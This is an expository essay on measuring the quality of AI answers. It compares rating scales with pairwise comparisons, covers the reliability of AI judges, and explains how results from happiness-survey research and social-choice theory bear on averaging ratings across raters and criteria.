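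These results favour the ordinal model partly because the researchers used an ordinal model to generate the simulated ratings. The simulations suggest that a developer who assumes even spacing would often fail to notice that one system is better, but they don't show how often the developer would mistake the worse system for the better one.

Evidence from AI leaderboards doesn't fill this gap. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* reports that correcting GPT-4's judgments changed the order of roughly one pair of models in ten. But the paper corrected for GPT-4's preferences for longer answers, for answers in one position on the page and for models from its own company, so the changes can't be attributed to uneven spacing.

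### The dispute over happiness surveys

Economists have argued about spacing most thoroughly in research on happiness. A standard American survey asks whether people are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that researchers can almost never tell from such answers which of two groups is happier on average.

Without an assumption about the distribution of happiness, one group can be ranked happier on average only under strict conditions. Nobody in the happier group may choose the bottom category, and nobody in the other group may choose the top one. The share of the happier group in the top category must also be at least as large as the share of the other group in the middle. Otherwise a few extremely happy or unhappy people, or differences hidden within the middle category, could reverse the averages. Bond and Lang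 (2018) retested nine well-known findings in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, the article's empirical companion, and found no pair of groups that met these conditions.

Assuming a bell curve settles the order only if both groups have exactly the same spread. Suppose the value of an answer from model P or Q is e^(cx), where x is its quality and c is a positive number. If x follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average value is e^(cμ + c²σ²/2), which rises with the spread. P and Q then tie when c is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3)/(4 − 0.25), or about 0.107, which makes each unit of quality worth 11% more than the one before it. Any larger c puts Q ahead. The ratings fit equally well whether value is x or e^(cx), so even the ordinal model's result in favour of P depends on an assumption about value.

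Bond and Lang used curves of this kind to reverse the main findings, including the Easterlin paradox, the observation that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer. They point out that incomes and wealth have very skewed distributions, and they see no reason to consider a bell curve more valid for happiness. They also tested the assumption that different groups used the same thresholds, and rejected it wherever the data allowed a test.

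Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that relabelling can reverse a result only if the effect runs in different directions at different parts of the scale. In the Easterlin data, a doubling of national income per person was associated with falls of about 3.7 percentage points in the share of people who were very happy and about 1.8 points in the share who were not too happy. With evenly spaced labels, the loss at the top outweighs the gain at the bottom. The two cancel if the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is 2.11 times the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy", as with labels of 1, 2 and 2.47.

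A larger ratio makes the effect of income positive, but no labelling makes it statistically significant. Even with the extreme labels 1, 2 and 2, a result at least that strong would occur by chance 13% of the time. Bond and Lang did obtain a significant reversal by also letting happiness vary within each category. Kaiser and Vendrik call that step highly speculative. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost every factor they examined.

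The disagreement is then about how people translate feelings into numbers. The economist Andrew Oswald called this translation the reporting function, and in 2008 he presented some evidence that it is close to a straight line. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) ran new experiments and found that the function departed slightly from a straight line and that people rarely used the scale very unevenly.

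They also measure how uneven a relabelling is by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between labels by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means equal gaps, and 1 means that a single gap covers the whole scale. The labels that cancel the Easterlin result score 0.36. Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on well-being. A plausible relabelling could reverse the sign of about 25% of the results. Allowing any relabelling, however extreme, raises this to about 60%. The share of results that are actually wrong must be smaller if most people use the scale almost evenly.

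Results with p-values below 0.001 were much more robust, and about 95% of them stayed significant at the usual 5% level under every relabelling. Ratios were much more fragile. For example, the estimated income needed to make up for losing a job varied substantially even under plausible spacings. The same patterns appeared in 16 economics papers that used rating scales for trust, attitudes to risk and political views.

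### What carries over to ratings of AI

Ratings of AI answers have an advantage over happiness surveys because a single judge can rate the answers of two models, which makes the thresholds between ratings more likely to be the same for both. In a happiness survey, each person rates only their own life, so a happier group is hard to tell from a group with lower standards.

The reassuring evidence about spacing is less relevant to ratings of AI answers because it comes mainly from people reporting their own well-being. Kaiser and Vendrik also note that departures from even spacing seem larger on scales with only three options. A rater of AI answers may give a 1 both to a useless answer and to one that could kill someone. The hate-speech study found that AI judges spaced the points differently from people at the severe end of the scale.

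A small departure from even spacing can also be enough to erase a difference between two averages. In the relabelling example, model A scored 3, 3 and 3 while model B scored 1, 4 and 5. Labels of 1, 2.19, 3.37, 4.11 and 5 make their averages equal, and the unevenness of these labels is only 0.11 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure. Changing the Easterlin result would take about three times as much unevenness.

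The distinction between signs and ratios probably applies to ratings of AI models too. The claim that one model beats another can hold under many different spacings of the scale points, but the claim that an update helped twice as much as the previous one is much less secure. So is a total score that trades helpfulness against harmlessness. Training that depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards has the same weakness.

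Developers can easily check whether relabelling the points on the scale could reverse the order of two models' average ratings. They compare the share of each model's answers that got at least a 2, at least a 3 and so on. If each model leads at some of these thresholds, a reversal is possible, and developers can calculate how uneven the gaps between points would have to be to cause it.

This check would miss the problem with P and Q, because it can't detect differences within the lowest category. Kaiser and Vendrik may be right that such differences are speculative for happiness, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that a continuous scale of life satisfaction gave almost the same results as separate categories. But a developer can read the AI answers rated 1 and see whether some are far worse than others. Adding finer categories may not help, since both people and AI models failed to use five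 ordered options for the most serious questions about hate speech. Yes-or-no questions about particular harms, or direct comparisons among the answers rated 1, would reveal more.

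## Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Raters can be reliable in three ways. They can give the same judgment when they see an item again, they can agree with other raters, and their judgments can track the quality they are supposed to measure. The first two don't guarantee the third, because raters can share a bias and apply it consistently. Comparisons should help with the first two, because a rater who compares two answers doesn't have to remember what a 4 means or interpret it the same way other raters do. Comparisons have no obvious advantage in tracking quality.

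### Repeating a judgment

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowd workers to rate 3,207 English words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). Workers saw 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. They changed their rating 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points, and more often after longer gaps. The researchers ran this test only on ratings, so it doesn't show whether workers are more consistent when making comparisons.

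Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler tested both formats in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Sixteen students rated English translations of German talks from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared pairs of the same translations. The researchers measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the students judged some items again, their average consistency with themselves was 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for comparisons. With so few students, this difference could easily be due to chance.

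AI judges can also give different verdicts when they repeat the same comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict. For each judge, this rate was above 20% on eight questions but no more than 6% on at least half of the 29. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. Their order varied between repeats, so some of the changes may come from a preference for one position.

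In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of two answers affects which one an AI judge prefers. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and showed every pair to 13 judges in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs when the six answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when all six came from one model. GPT-5-Chat's figures were 14% and 44%. Order within a pair can't affect a judge that scores one answer at a time, although anchors can still affect its scores.

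### Agreement between raters

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also had workers judge the same terms by best-worst scaling. A worker sees four terms and picks the most positive and the most negative, which settles five of the six pairwise comparisons among them. A term's score is the percentage of times workers chose it as most positive minus the percentage of times they chose it as most negative.

The researchers split the judgments for each format into two random halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many judgments to reach 0.95. Its advantage was largest for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

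This comparison counts one choice among four terms as equal to one rating. But the worker has to read four terms and make two decisions for each choice, so some of the advantage may come from doing more work per judgment. The correlations are also high because each half averages many judgments. In Kreutzer and colleagues' study, agreement between individual raters was only 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. By the standard formula, averaging ten raters would raise an agreement of 0.23 to about 0.75.

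Kreutzer and colleagues then subtracted each rater's mean from that person's ratings and divided by the standard deviation. This removed differences in severity and spread, and raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. They had no similar correction for comparisons.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites the 2017 result as a reason to use best-worst scaling to measure how intense a piece of praise is. It uses 718 judgments of four sentences each. The paper applies the method to AI behaviour but doesn't repeat the 2017 test against ratings.

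Measured agreement on comparisons also depends heavily on how ties are counted. In *MindTailor* (2026), which describes an emotional support system, pairs of AI judges agreed on 66–76% of comparisons when a tie counted as an answer, and on 82–91% of those that neither judge called a tie.

Removing disputed items also raises agreement. Agreement on the comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* was initially 0.49, where 1 is perfect. Nvidia's researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.84. Dropping pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.88. That is higher than the 0.79 for the dataset's helpfulness ratings, but the comparisons reached it only after the researchers had removed many of the disagreements.

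### Tracking quality

Seeing two answers side by side makes small differences easier to notice, including differences that shouldn't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this using four open-weight language models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges. They rewrote the answer in each pair that the judge liked less, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. The judge then preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons. When the researchers instead inferred preferences from scores on a scale of 1 to 7, only about 9% of preferences flipped.

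They also built pairs in which both answers followed all the formatting instructions, and told the judges to consider nothing else, so the correct result was a tie. The scores tied 85–93% of the time, but when comparing the answers directly, the judges declared a tie only 2–7% of the time, although they had that option.

Some of this robustness may come from scores being too coarse to register small differences. Suppose a judge's impression of answer A is 5.2 and its impression of answer B is 4.9, and an assertive tone adds 0.5 to B. B now wins a direct comparison, but if the judge rounds to whole numbers, both answers score 5 before and after the change. Rounding would also hide a real improvement of 0.5, and a judge that gave every answer a 7 would pass the tie test perfectly.

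Tripathi and colleagues calculated each score as an average over the seven points, weighted by the probability the judge gave each point. Such averages could register small differences, so exact ties in 85–93% of cases suggest that the averages were rounded or the judges put almost all their probability on one number. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) describes similar findings, in which AI scores cluster on a few values and rarely fall at the ends of the scale.

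Annotators can prefer one of two answers that have equal scores. In HelpSteer2-Preference, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators favoured one of them overall in 45.5% of cases.

Coarseness is only part of the explanation. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. Comparisons and scores both usually favored the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, but scores stayed about as accurate as before. The scores therefore reflected differences in quality rather than tone. However, a broken instruction is easy to check, and the result may not extend to subtler differences, such as how well an answer explains something.

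### When ratings contradict comparisons

If ratings and comparisons measured the same thing precisely, the comparisons would follow from the ratings. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both separately. People and GPT-3.5 rated answers from 1 to 7 and also compared them in pairs, with "equal" as an option.

| Result for a pair of answers | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
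| Ratings and comparison agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings tie, comparison has a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ratings have a winner, comparison ties | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Ratings and comparison have opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed almost 60% of the time, but most disagreements involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

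Ordinary disagreement between people probably explains much of this. When four people compared the same pairs, the fourth agreed with the majority of the other three only 62.7% of the time, even when a tie called by just one side counted as half an agreement. Two sets of comparisons from different people would therefore also have contradicted each other often.

Newer judges have the same problem. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its own comparisons for 78% of pairs when the answers differed widely in quality, but for 42% when all the answers came from one model. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes many such conflicts to coarse scales. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's scores conflicted with its comparisons for 28% of pairs. A 100-point scale with probability-weighted scores reduced this to 23%, removing only about a fifth of the conflicts.

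The format used for evaluation can also affect which training method seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. With 553 test prompts, the 0.7-point difference could easily be chance, but the comparison-trained model no longer had its 5.9-point lead.

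### Cycles and extra options

Comparisons, unlike ratings, can break transitivity, as when a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. Tripathi and colleagues found this in 10.8% of cases for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

Many violations of transitivity involve ties. Wang and colleagues found at least one violation in 11.7% of sets of four answers when GPT-4o was the judge. For the Llama judges they examined, the most common pattern was that the judge called A and B equal and B and C equal, but not A and C. They recorded a tie whenever a verdict changed with the order of the answers, which creates extra ties. When they instead added up the judge's probabilities from both orders, the rate fell to 2.8%.

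Feng and colleagues counted how many of a judge's verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking of six answers. Each question has 30 verdicts, because all 15 pairs are judged in both orders. On the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed 4.08 changes on average. Of these, 3.75 were for pairs with inconsistent verdicts in the two orders, each of which needs at least one change. Most of the apparent incoherence is therefore sensitivity to order. Human raters' verdicts needed 6.52 changes, including 4.98 for such pairs, but different people judged the two orders, so the human figure also includes disagreement between raters.

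The order of two answers can also depend on which other answers are present. Tripathi and colleagues asked judges to rank A, B and C, then replaced C with D. The order of A and B reversed in 7–11% of cases when C was last in the list and in 14–17% when it was first. Some of these reversals may be random, since judges also change their verdicts when nothing else changes. But the larger effect of replacing the first answer suggests that judges use it as a standard for the others.

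### Reward models trained on each format

*HelpSteer2-Preference* directly tests the two formats as training data. Nvidia's researchers trained reward models on ratings and on comparisons of the same answers to the same prompts. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model picks the better of two answers.

| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
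|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, predicted by regression | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with more weight on stronger preferences | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| The same, with a final adjustment to the model's weights | 94.1 |

Plain Bradley-Terry training did worst. Adding the strength of each preference closed most of the gap, so the amount of information in the labels seems to have mattered more than their format. Training on ratings and comparisons together did better than training on either alone.

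The experiment doesn't fully separate the two kinds of judgment, though. Annotators saw both answers, rated each one and then compared them, so they could choose each rating with the other answer in mind. That may be why the difference between two ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. Ratings might be less useful when people see only one answer at a time.

Kreutzer and colleagues did collect ratings and comparisons separately, and ratings worked better there too. They trained one reward model on standardised ratings and another on comparisons. The ratings model's rankings of translations agreed more closely with an automatic measure of how much editing a translation needs to match a human one. But the training data covered only 800 translations, and the researchers had chosen pairs that differed clearly in quality, so the ratings didn't have to capture very fine distinctions.

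### What a reliability statistic describes

Reliability statistics from educational testing can mislead evaluators who apply them to AI judges. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide whether each short science answer made each point on a list of ten. Zhu had built the answers from these points and so knew the correct verdicts.

KR-20, a common statistic, measures how consistently the items on a yes-or-no test rank the people who take it. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts on 180 answers and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. KR-20 therefore does not measure the judge's reliability here, because a perfect judge would get almost the same value.

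KR-20 mostly reflects how much the answers vary. If they all contain about the same number of correct points, any judge has little to rank, and KR-20 is low. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge's errors can even raise KR-20, because being too generous to some answers on every point makes the points seem more consistent with one another.

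Zhu applies the same objection to the minimum reliability of 0.70 that Choi, Park and colleagues set for AI judges, because that figure also rises when the answers vary more in quality. The same effect may also help explain why the correlation for ratings in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study fell from 0.95 for all terms to 0.17 for the 83 positive phrases with a negation. Those phrases probably cover a narrow part of the scale, so small errors can change their order. Best-worst scaling still did much better on the same phrases, and comparing formats on the same items is fairer than comparing reliability figures from different studies.

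Measuring the judge itself requires correct labels or deliberate changes to its instructions. Using correct labels, Zhu reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of missing points and rejected only 0.1% of points that were present. These rates show that the judge is lenient, which KR-20 cannot show.

### When each format does better

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same 11 open-weight judges on both comparisons and ratings, using five sets of answer pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs where the judge agreed with people about which answer was better. When a judge rated answers from 1 to 5, the answer with the higher score counted as its choice.

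| Test set | Comparisons | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (LLMBar-Natural) | 83.1% | 77.8% |
| Instructions with an appealing wrong answer (LLMBar-Adversarial) | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Conversations (MT-Bench) | 74.6% | 68.4% |
| Summaries (InstruSum) | 70.2% | 60.8% |
| Varied instructions (HREF) | 72.0% | 67.2% |
| Average | 72.3% | 67.8% |

Comparisons did better than scores on four of the five sets. Ties may account for part of their lead. If scores tied on 9% of pairs, counting every tie as a mistake instead of breaking it by a coin toss would lower their accuracy by 4.5 points, the whole average difference. The correct labels also come from people's comparisons, which may favour comparisons over scores.

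Scores did better than comparisons only where the worse answer was designed to look attractive. This fits Tripathi and colleagues' experiments, in which making low-ranked models' answers more assertive moved those models well up a leaderboard based on comparisons but had less effect on one based on scores. Developers should therefore be wary of training on an AI judge's comparisons, because training rewards the model for adopting whatever style the judge prefers.

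Ratings are useful for deciding whether an answer is good enough. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a reward model trained on ratings gave scores mostly between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard answers that score below 3. The best model trained on comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only when compared with scores for other answers to the same prompt.

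Rating 1,000 answers once each takes 1,000 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 499,500. Best-worst scaling makes comparisons practical, because 1,500 to 2,000 sets of four are enough to give each answer a score. But it works only if comparing the answers makes sense, which is doubtful when one is a poem and another is medical advice.

Comparisons are most useful when the answers are close in quality but differ in relevant ways, and when raters use the scale differently. A fixed standard can make comparisons safer to rely on. When Shi and colleagues gave the judges a reference answer written by GPT-4o and told them how to use it, average agreement with people rose to 79.1% for comparisons and 73.6% for scores. On the set with appealing wrong answers, comparisons then beat scores, 74.9% to 71.7%.

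## Does an average still mean something when raters and criteria differ?

A published score usually averages over several raters, and often over several criteria, such as accuracy and tone. Even if every rater is consistent and uses evenly spaced points, so that each rater's scores form an interval scale, the average can still depend on an arbitrary choice, because a point may represent a larger difference in value for one rater than for another.

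### When units differ

The measurement theorists Louis Narens and Duncan Luce use two raters and two items to illustrate the problem. The last two rows of the table show the same judgments with the first rater's scores multiplied by 10 and the second rater's by 2.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item a | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Item b | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Item a, new units | 20 | 6 | 13 | 11.0 |
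| Item b, new units | 30 | 2 | 16 | 7.7 |

Each multiplication is an admissible transformation of that rater's scale, but together they move the higher mean from a to b. Different zeros don't affect which mean is higher, because they cancel out of the difference between two means. Comparing means therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero. Roberts makes the same point in *Measurement of Pollution* with weight and height. Whether one person's average of the two exceeds another's depends on whether weight is measured in pounds or kilograms.

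The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. Changing the units multiplies every item's geometric mean by the same factor, here √20, so a stays ahead. But this average needs a true zero. If the second rater adds 10 to both of the original scores, a gets 2 and 13 while b gets 3 and 11, and b leads 5.7 to 5.1. Nobody has shown that a 0 or a 1 on a quality scale marks the absence of quality, so the geometric mean rarely solves the problem for ratings.

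### Which average suits which scale

Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, work out which averages are possible for each type of scale. They build on Luce's principle that if the scores change in a way their scale allows, the average should change only in a way its own scale allows. They also require agreement, meaning that if all raters give an item the same score, the average is that score. A further condition, symmetry, means that it doesn't matter which rater gave which score.

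Suppose each rater uses a ratio scale with its own unit, and all scores are positive. If the average must be continuous and also on a ratio scale, it can only be the geometric mean. If the raters instead use interval scales with a shared unit but separate zeros, and the average is also on an interval scale, it can only be the arithmetic mean. Both results assume symmetry, meaning that swapping the raters' scores doesn't change the average. Without symmetry, raters can have different weights, but the average is still a weighted geometric mean in the first case and a weighted arithmetic mean in the second. *Determining merged relative scores* reaches a similar result from a weaker requirement, that only the order of the averages has to stay the same when units change. Any continuous rule for positive scores that meets this requirement ranks items by a product of the scores, each raised to a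 fixed power.

In *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, Marichal and Mesiar (2009) study scores that convey only order. When all raters share one ordinal scale, the continuous rules that satisfy agreement and symmetry return the score at a fixed rank, such as the lowest or the third highest. For an odd number of raters, the median is the only such rule that treats the top and bottom of the scale alike.

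| What the raters' scales have in common | Average that remains |
|---|---|
| Ratio scales, each with its own unit | Geometric mean |
| Interval scales with one unit and separate zeros | Arithmetic mean |
| One shared ordinal scale | Median, or another fixed place in the order |
| Interval scales, each with its own unit and zero | One rater's score |
| Separate ordinal scales | One rater's score |

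The choice of mean matters when an evaluator reports results relative to a baseline system. In an example Roberts retells, Fleming and Wallace (1986) took published results for three computer systems on five benchmarks, divided each result by one chosen system's result on the same benchmark, and averaged the ratios.

| Baseline and type of mean | System R | System M | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
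| R, arithmetic | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| M, arithmetic | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| R, geometric | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| M, geometric | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The arithmetic mean ranks Z first when R is the baseline, but ranks R first when M is the baseline. The geometric mean ranks R first with either baseline. It works here because benchmark results have a true zero.

### Arrow, Sen and comparable units

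Economists faced the same problem when they tried to combine people's preferences into a ranking for society. Suppose three raters rank three answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all four of the conditions that *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) lists. The rule must produce an overall ranking from every possible set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the overall ranking must place that option higher. The overall order of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. And no person may be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

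Amartya Sen argued, in what became the most influential diagnosis of Arrow's impossibility theorem, that rankings carry too little information. Arrow's conditions no longer conflict if each person's utility is a number and the units are comparable across people, because one can then add up the utilities and rank options by the total. If the units can't be compared, the impossibility returns, even with cardinal utilities for each person.

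Suppose two raters use separate interval scales, and rater 1 prefers a to b while rater 2 prefers b to a. Each rater's unit and zero can be changed independently, turning that rater's two scores into any other two numbers in the same order. If a rule uses only the scores of the two items, and changes of scale may not affect its result, then it must settle every disagreement of this form in the same way. Either the same rater always wins, or the result is always a tie. But constant ties lead to a contradiction. If raters 1 and 2 give a the scores (5, 1), a′ the scores (6, 2) and b the scores (3, 3), then a and a′ both tie with b and so with each other, although both raters prefer a′. One rater must therefore decide every disagreement.

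Adding up scores becomes meaningful if the raters share a unit, even if their zero points differ. Suppose every rater's scores change from x to kx plus a constant, where k is positive and the same for everyone but the constant can vary by rater. When we compare two options' totals, the constants cancel and the difference is multiplied by k, so the same option stays ahead. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether the raters share a unit.

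Sharing only the order of levels helps less. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, whose result Nebel restates, considered rules that use only this order, count every improvement, treat people alike and ignore anyone who is equally well off in both options. Any such rule must give absolute priority to either the worst-off or the best-off person affected. The median avoids this because it does not count every improvement. Scores of 1, 3, 5 and 2, 3, 5 have the same median, although one rater's score rises from 1 to 2.

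### Criteria on different kinds of scale

Raters at least answer the same question. Criteria may not even share a type of scale. An evaluator might count factual errors, which gives a ratio scale, rate helpfulness on what is at best an interval scale, and only rank answers by tone. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, examine a theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures. Each group of criteria has an ordinal, interval or ratio scale. Criteria within a group may be comparable with one another, but criteria in different groups are not. An overall ranking of at least three items is supposed to meet these conditions:

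- It exists for every possible combination of scores, and the order of two items depends only on their own scores.
- An item that is better on every criterion is better overall.
- Very small changes in scores cannot reverse a definite preference (continuity).
- Changing the scale of one group, independently of the others, never changes the ranking.

By the theorem, one group of criteria then determines the entire ranking. The other groups don't even break ties.

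An example with two criteria shows why. Suppose one answer scores 1 for accuracy and −1 for style, and another scores 0 for both. If the first answer is better, it must stay better when the unit of each criterion is changed separately, so an answer with 0.001 and −1,000 also beats one with two zeros. As the gain in accuracy shrinks to zero, continuity implies that an answer with 0 and −1,000 is still at least as good as one with two zeros, so a large loss of style does no harm. If the first answer is worse, the same reasoning makes a large gain in accuracy worthless. The two answers can't tie, because an answer with 2 and −0.5 would then also tie with the one with two zeros, even though it is better on both criteria than the answer with 1 and −1.

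The geometric mean seems to be an exception to this because it combines ratio scales with separate units, but it works only when all scores are positive. Two negative scores have a positive product, so the geometric mean can rank a worse item higher.

Hedden and Nebel consider several solutions. One is to drop continuity, which would allow ranking items by safety and using style only to break ties. The slightest difference in safety would then outweigh any difference in style, and they find such absolute priorities highly implausible for many concepts. Another is to rank one item above another only when it is at least as good on every criterion, but this would leave many pairs unranked. A third is to insist that the criteria are comparable after all. Hedden and Nebel doubt this, since it seems nonsensical to compare how free a country's elections are with how well it protects civil liberties.

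They prefer to reject the last condition, about changes of scale. A ranking should not depend on whether someone writes pounds or kilograms, but bare numbers cannot distinguish a change of unit from a real change in the things measured. If the recorded lengths of all objects double, the objects may have grown, or the observer may have switched from inches to half inches. The condition requires the same ranking in both cases.

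### Values as quantities with units

Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, proposes applying rules for combining welfare to quantities such as "1 util" rather than to bare numbers such as 1. For an example with familiar units, suppose an evaluator considers one factual error as bad as a 20-second wait. Answer P has no errors and takes 30 seconds, while answer Q has one error and takes 20 seconds. Measured in errors, P's total is 30/20 = 1.5 and Q's is 1 + 20/20 = 2, so P is better.

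If both waits actually triple, P takes 90 seconds and has a penalty of 4.5, while Q takes 60 seconds and has a penalty of 4. Q is now better, which is reasonable. If the evaluator instead measures the original waits in thirds of a second, the numbers are again 90 and 60, but the exchange rate becomes 60 units per error, so the penalties stay at 1.5 for P and 2 for Q. The longer waits change the ranking and the new unit does not, as should be the case. A framework that uses only the numbers 90 and 60 has to treat the two cases alike, so it must forbid the trade-off.

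Early measures of air pollution, which Roberts describes, show how much a total depends on the exchange rate between the things being added. By total mass, carbon monoxide made up more than half of American air pollution. That statement is meaningful because it holds in every unit of mass, but a gram of carbon monoxide does far less harm than a gram of nitrogen oxides. Official health standards allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide and 330 of nitrogen oxides. Another index divided the amount of each pollutant by its tolerable level before adding, which put carbon monoxide's share at just over 2%. This result doesn't depend on the units either, but the index implies that five pollutants at 20% of their tolerable levels are as bad as one at 100%, and no choice of units can establish that.

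Nebel also shows that a rule can combine purely ordinal scales without a dictator. The rule sets a level for each person and prefers the option that puts more people above their levels, using a fixed order of people to break ties. An evaluator could do the same with criteria such as accuracy and tone by setting a pass mark for each and counting passes. Setting the pass marks doesn't require comparing accuracy with tone, but counting passes gives each pass the same weight, and someone has to decide whether that is appropriate.

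This reply to Khmelnitskaya shows that a combined score is logically possible, though Hedden and Nebel deliberately leave open which one is right for any particular concept. The reply helps less with raters. Two people can use a clock to check whether they mean the same thing by a second, but evaluators have no comparable instrument for checking whether one rater's point is worth as much as another's. Nebel acknowledges that some philosophers might defend the condition about changes of scale by arguing that nobody could know the correct ranking if it depended on undetectable differences.

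### Standardising each rater

Researchers often try to create a common unit by subtracting each rater's mean from their scores and dividing by their standard deviation. Kreutzer and colleagues did this with ratings of translations, and Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's prices by their standard deviation. The method assumes that every rater cares equally about the differences among the items and saw items of similar quality.

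Suppose two raters score three answers:

| | Rater X | Rater Y | Mean | Mean after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.09 |
| Answer B | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.26 |
| Answer C | 1 | 3 | 2 | −0.35 |

Standardising moves the lead from A to B. That may be a fair correction if X merely uses more of the scale than Y. But if X has noticed that B and C contain dangerous advice, standardising discards the most important information in the table. The scores are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two.

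The result also depends on C. If X had given C a 3 and Y had given it a 4, A would have stayed ahead of B after standardising, even though neither rater's opinion of A or B had changed. Standardising avoids a dictator because it violates Arrow's condition that the ranking of two items may depend only on how raters judge those two.

Standardising each rater's scores distorts averages more when raters see different items. Suppose one rater gives a strong model's answers 4, 5, 4 and 5, and another gives a weak model's answers 1, 2, 1 and 2. After standardising, both models average 0. Having both raters score some of the same answers would show whether one is stricter, but not whether a rater whose scores vary more cares more about the differences or just uses a wider range of numbers.

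A developer might still standardise for fairness, so that raters who use extreme scores don't have more influence. This decision to give raters an equal say needs its own defence, because it would be appropriate even if their values differed in strength.

### Medians need shared categories

The median requires no unit, but it requires every rater to mean the same thing by each category. Suppose three raters give item a scores of 3, 2 and 5, and item b scores of 2, 4 and 1. The medians are 3 for a and 2 for b. If the third rater had been more lenient and given b a 4 instead of a 1, b's median would rise to 4 and b would lead, even though every rater still ranks the two items as before and two of the three prefer a. Marichal and Mesiar prove more generally that when raters relabel their ordinal scales independently, a continuous average that satisfies agreement can only copy one rater's score.

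### What pooled comparisons add up to

Comparisons have no unit, but developers who collect them instead of ratings still need a rule for combining them, because they train one reward model on many people's comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training amounts to a Borda count, a voting method that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

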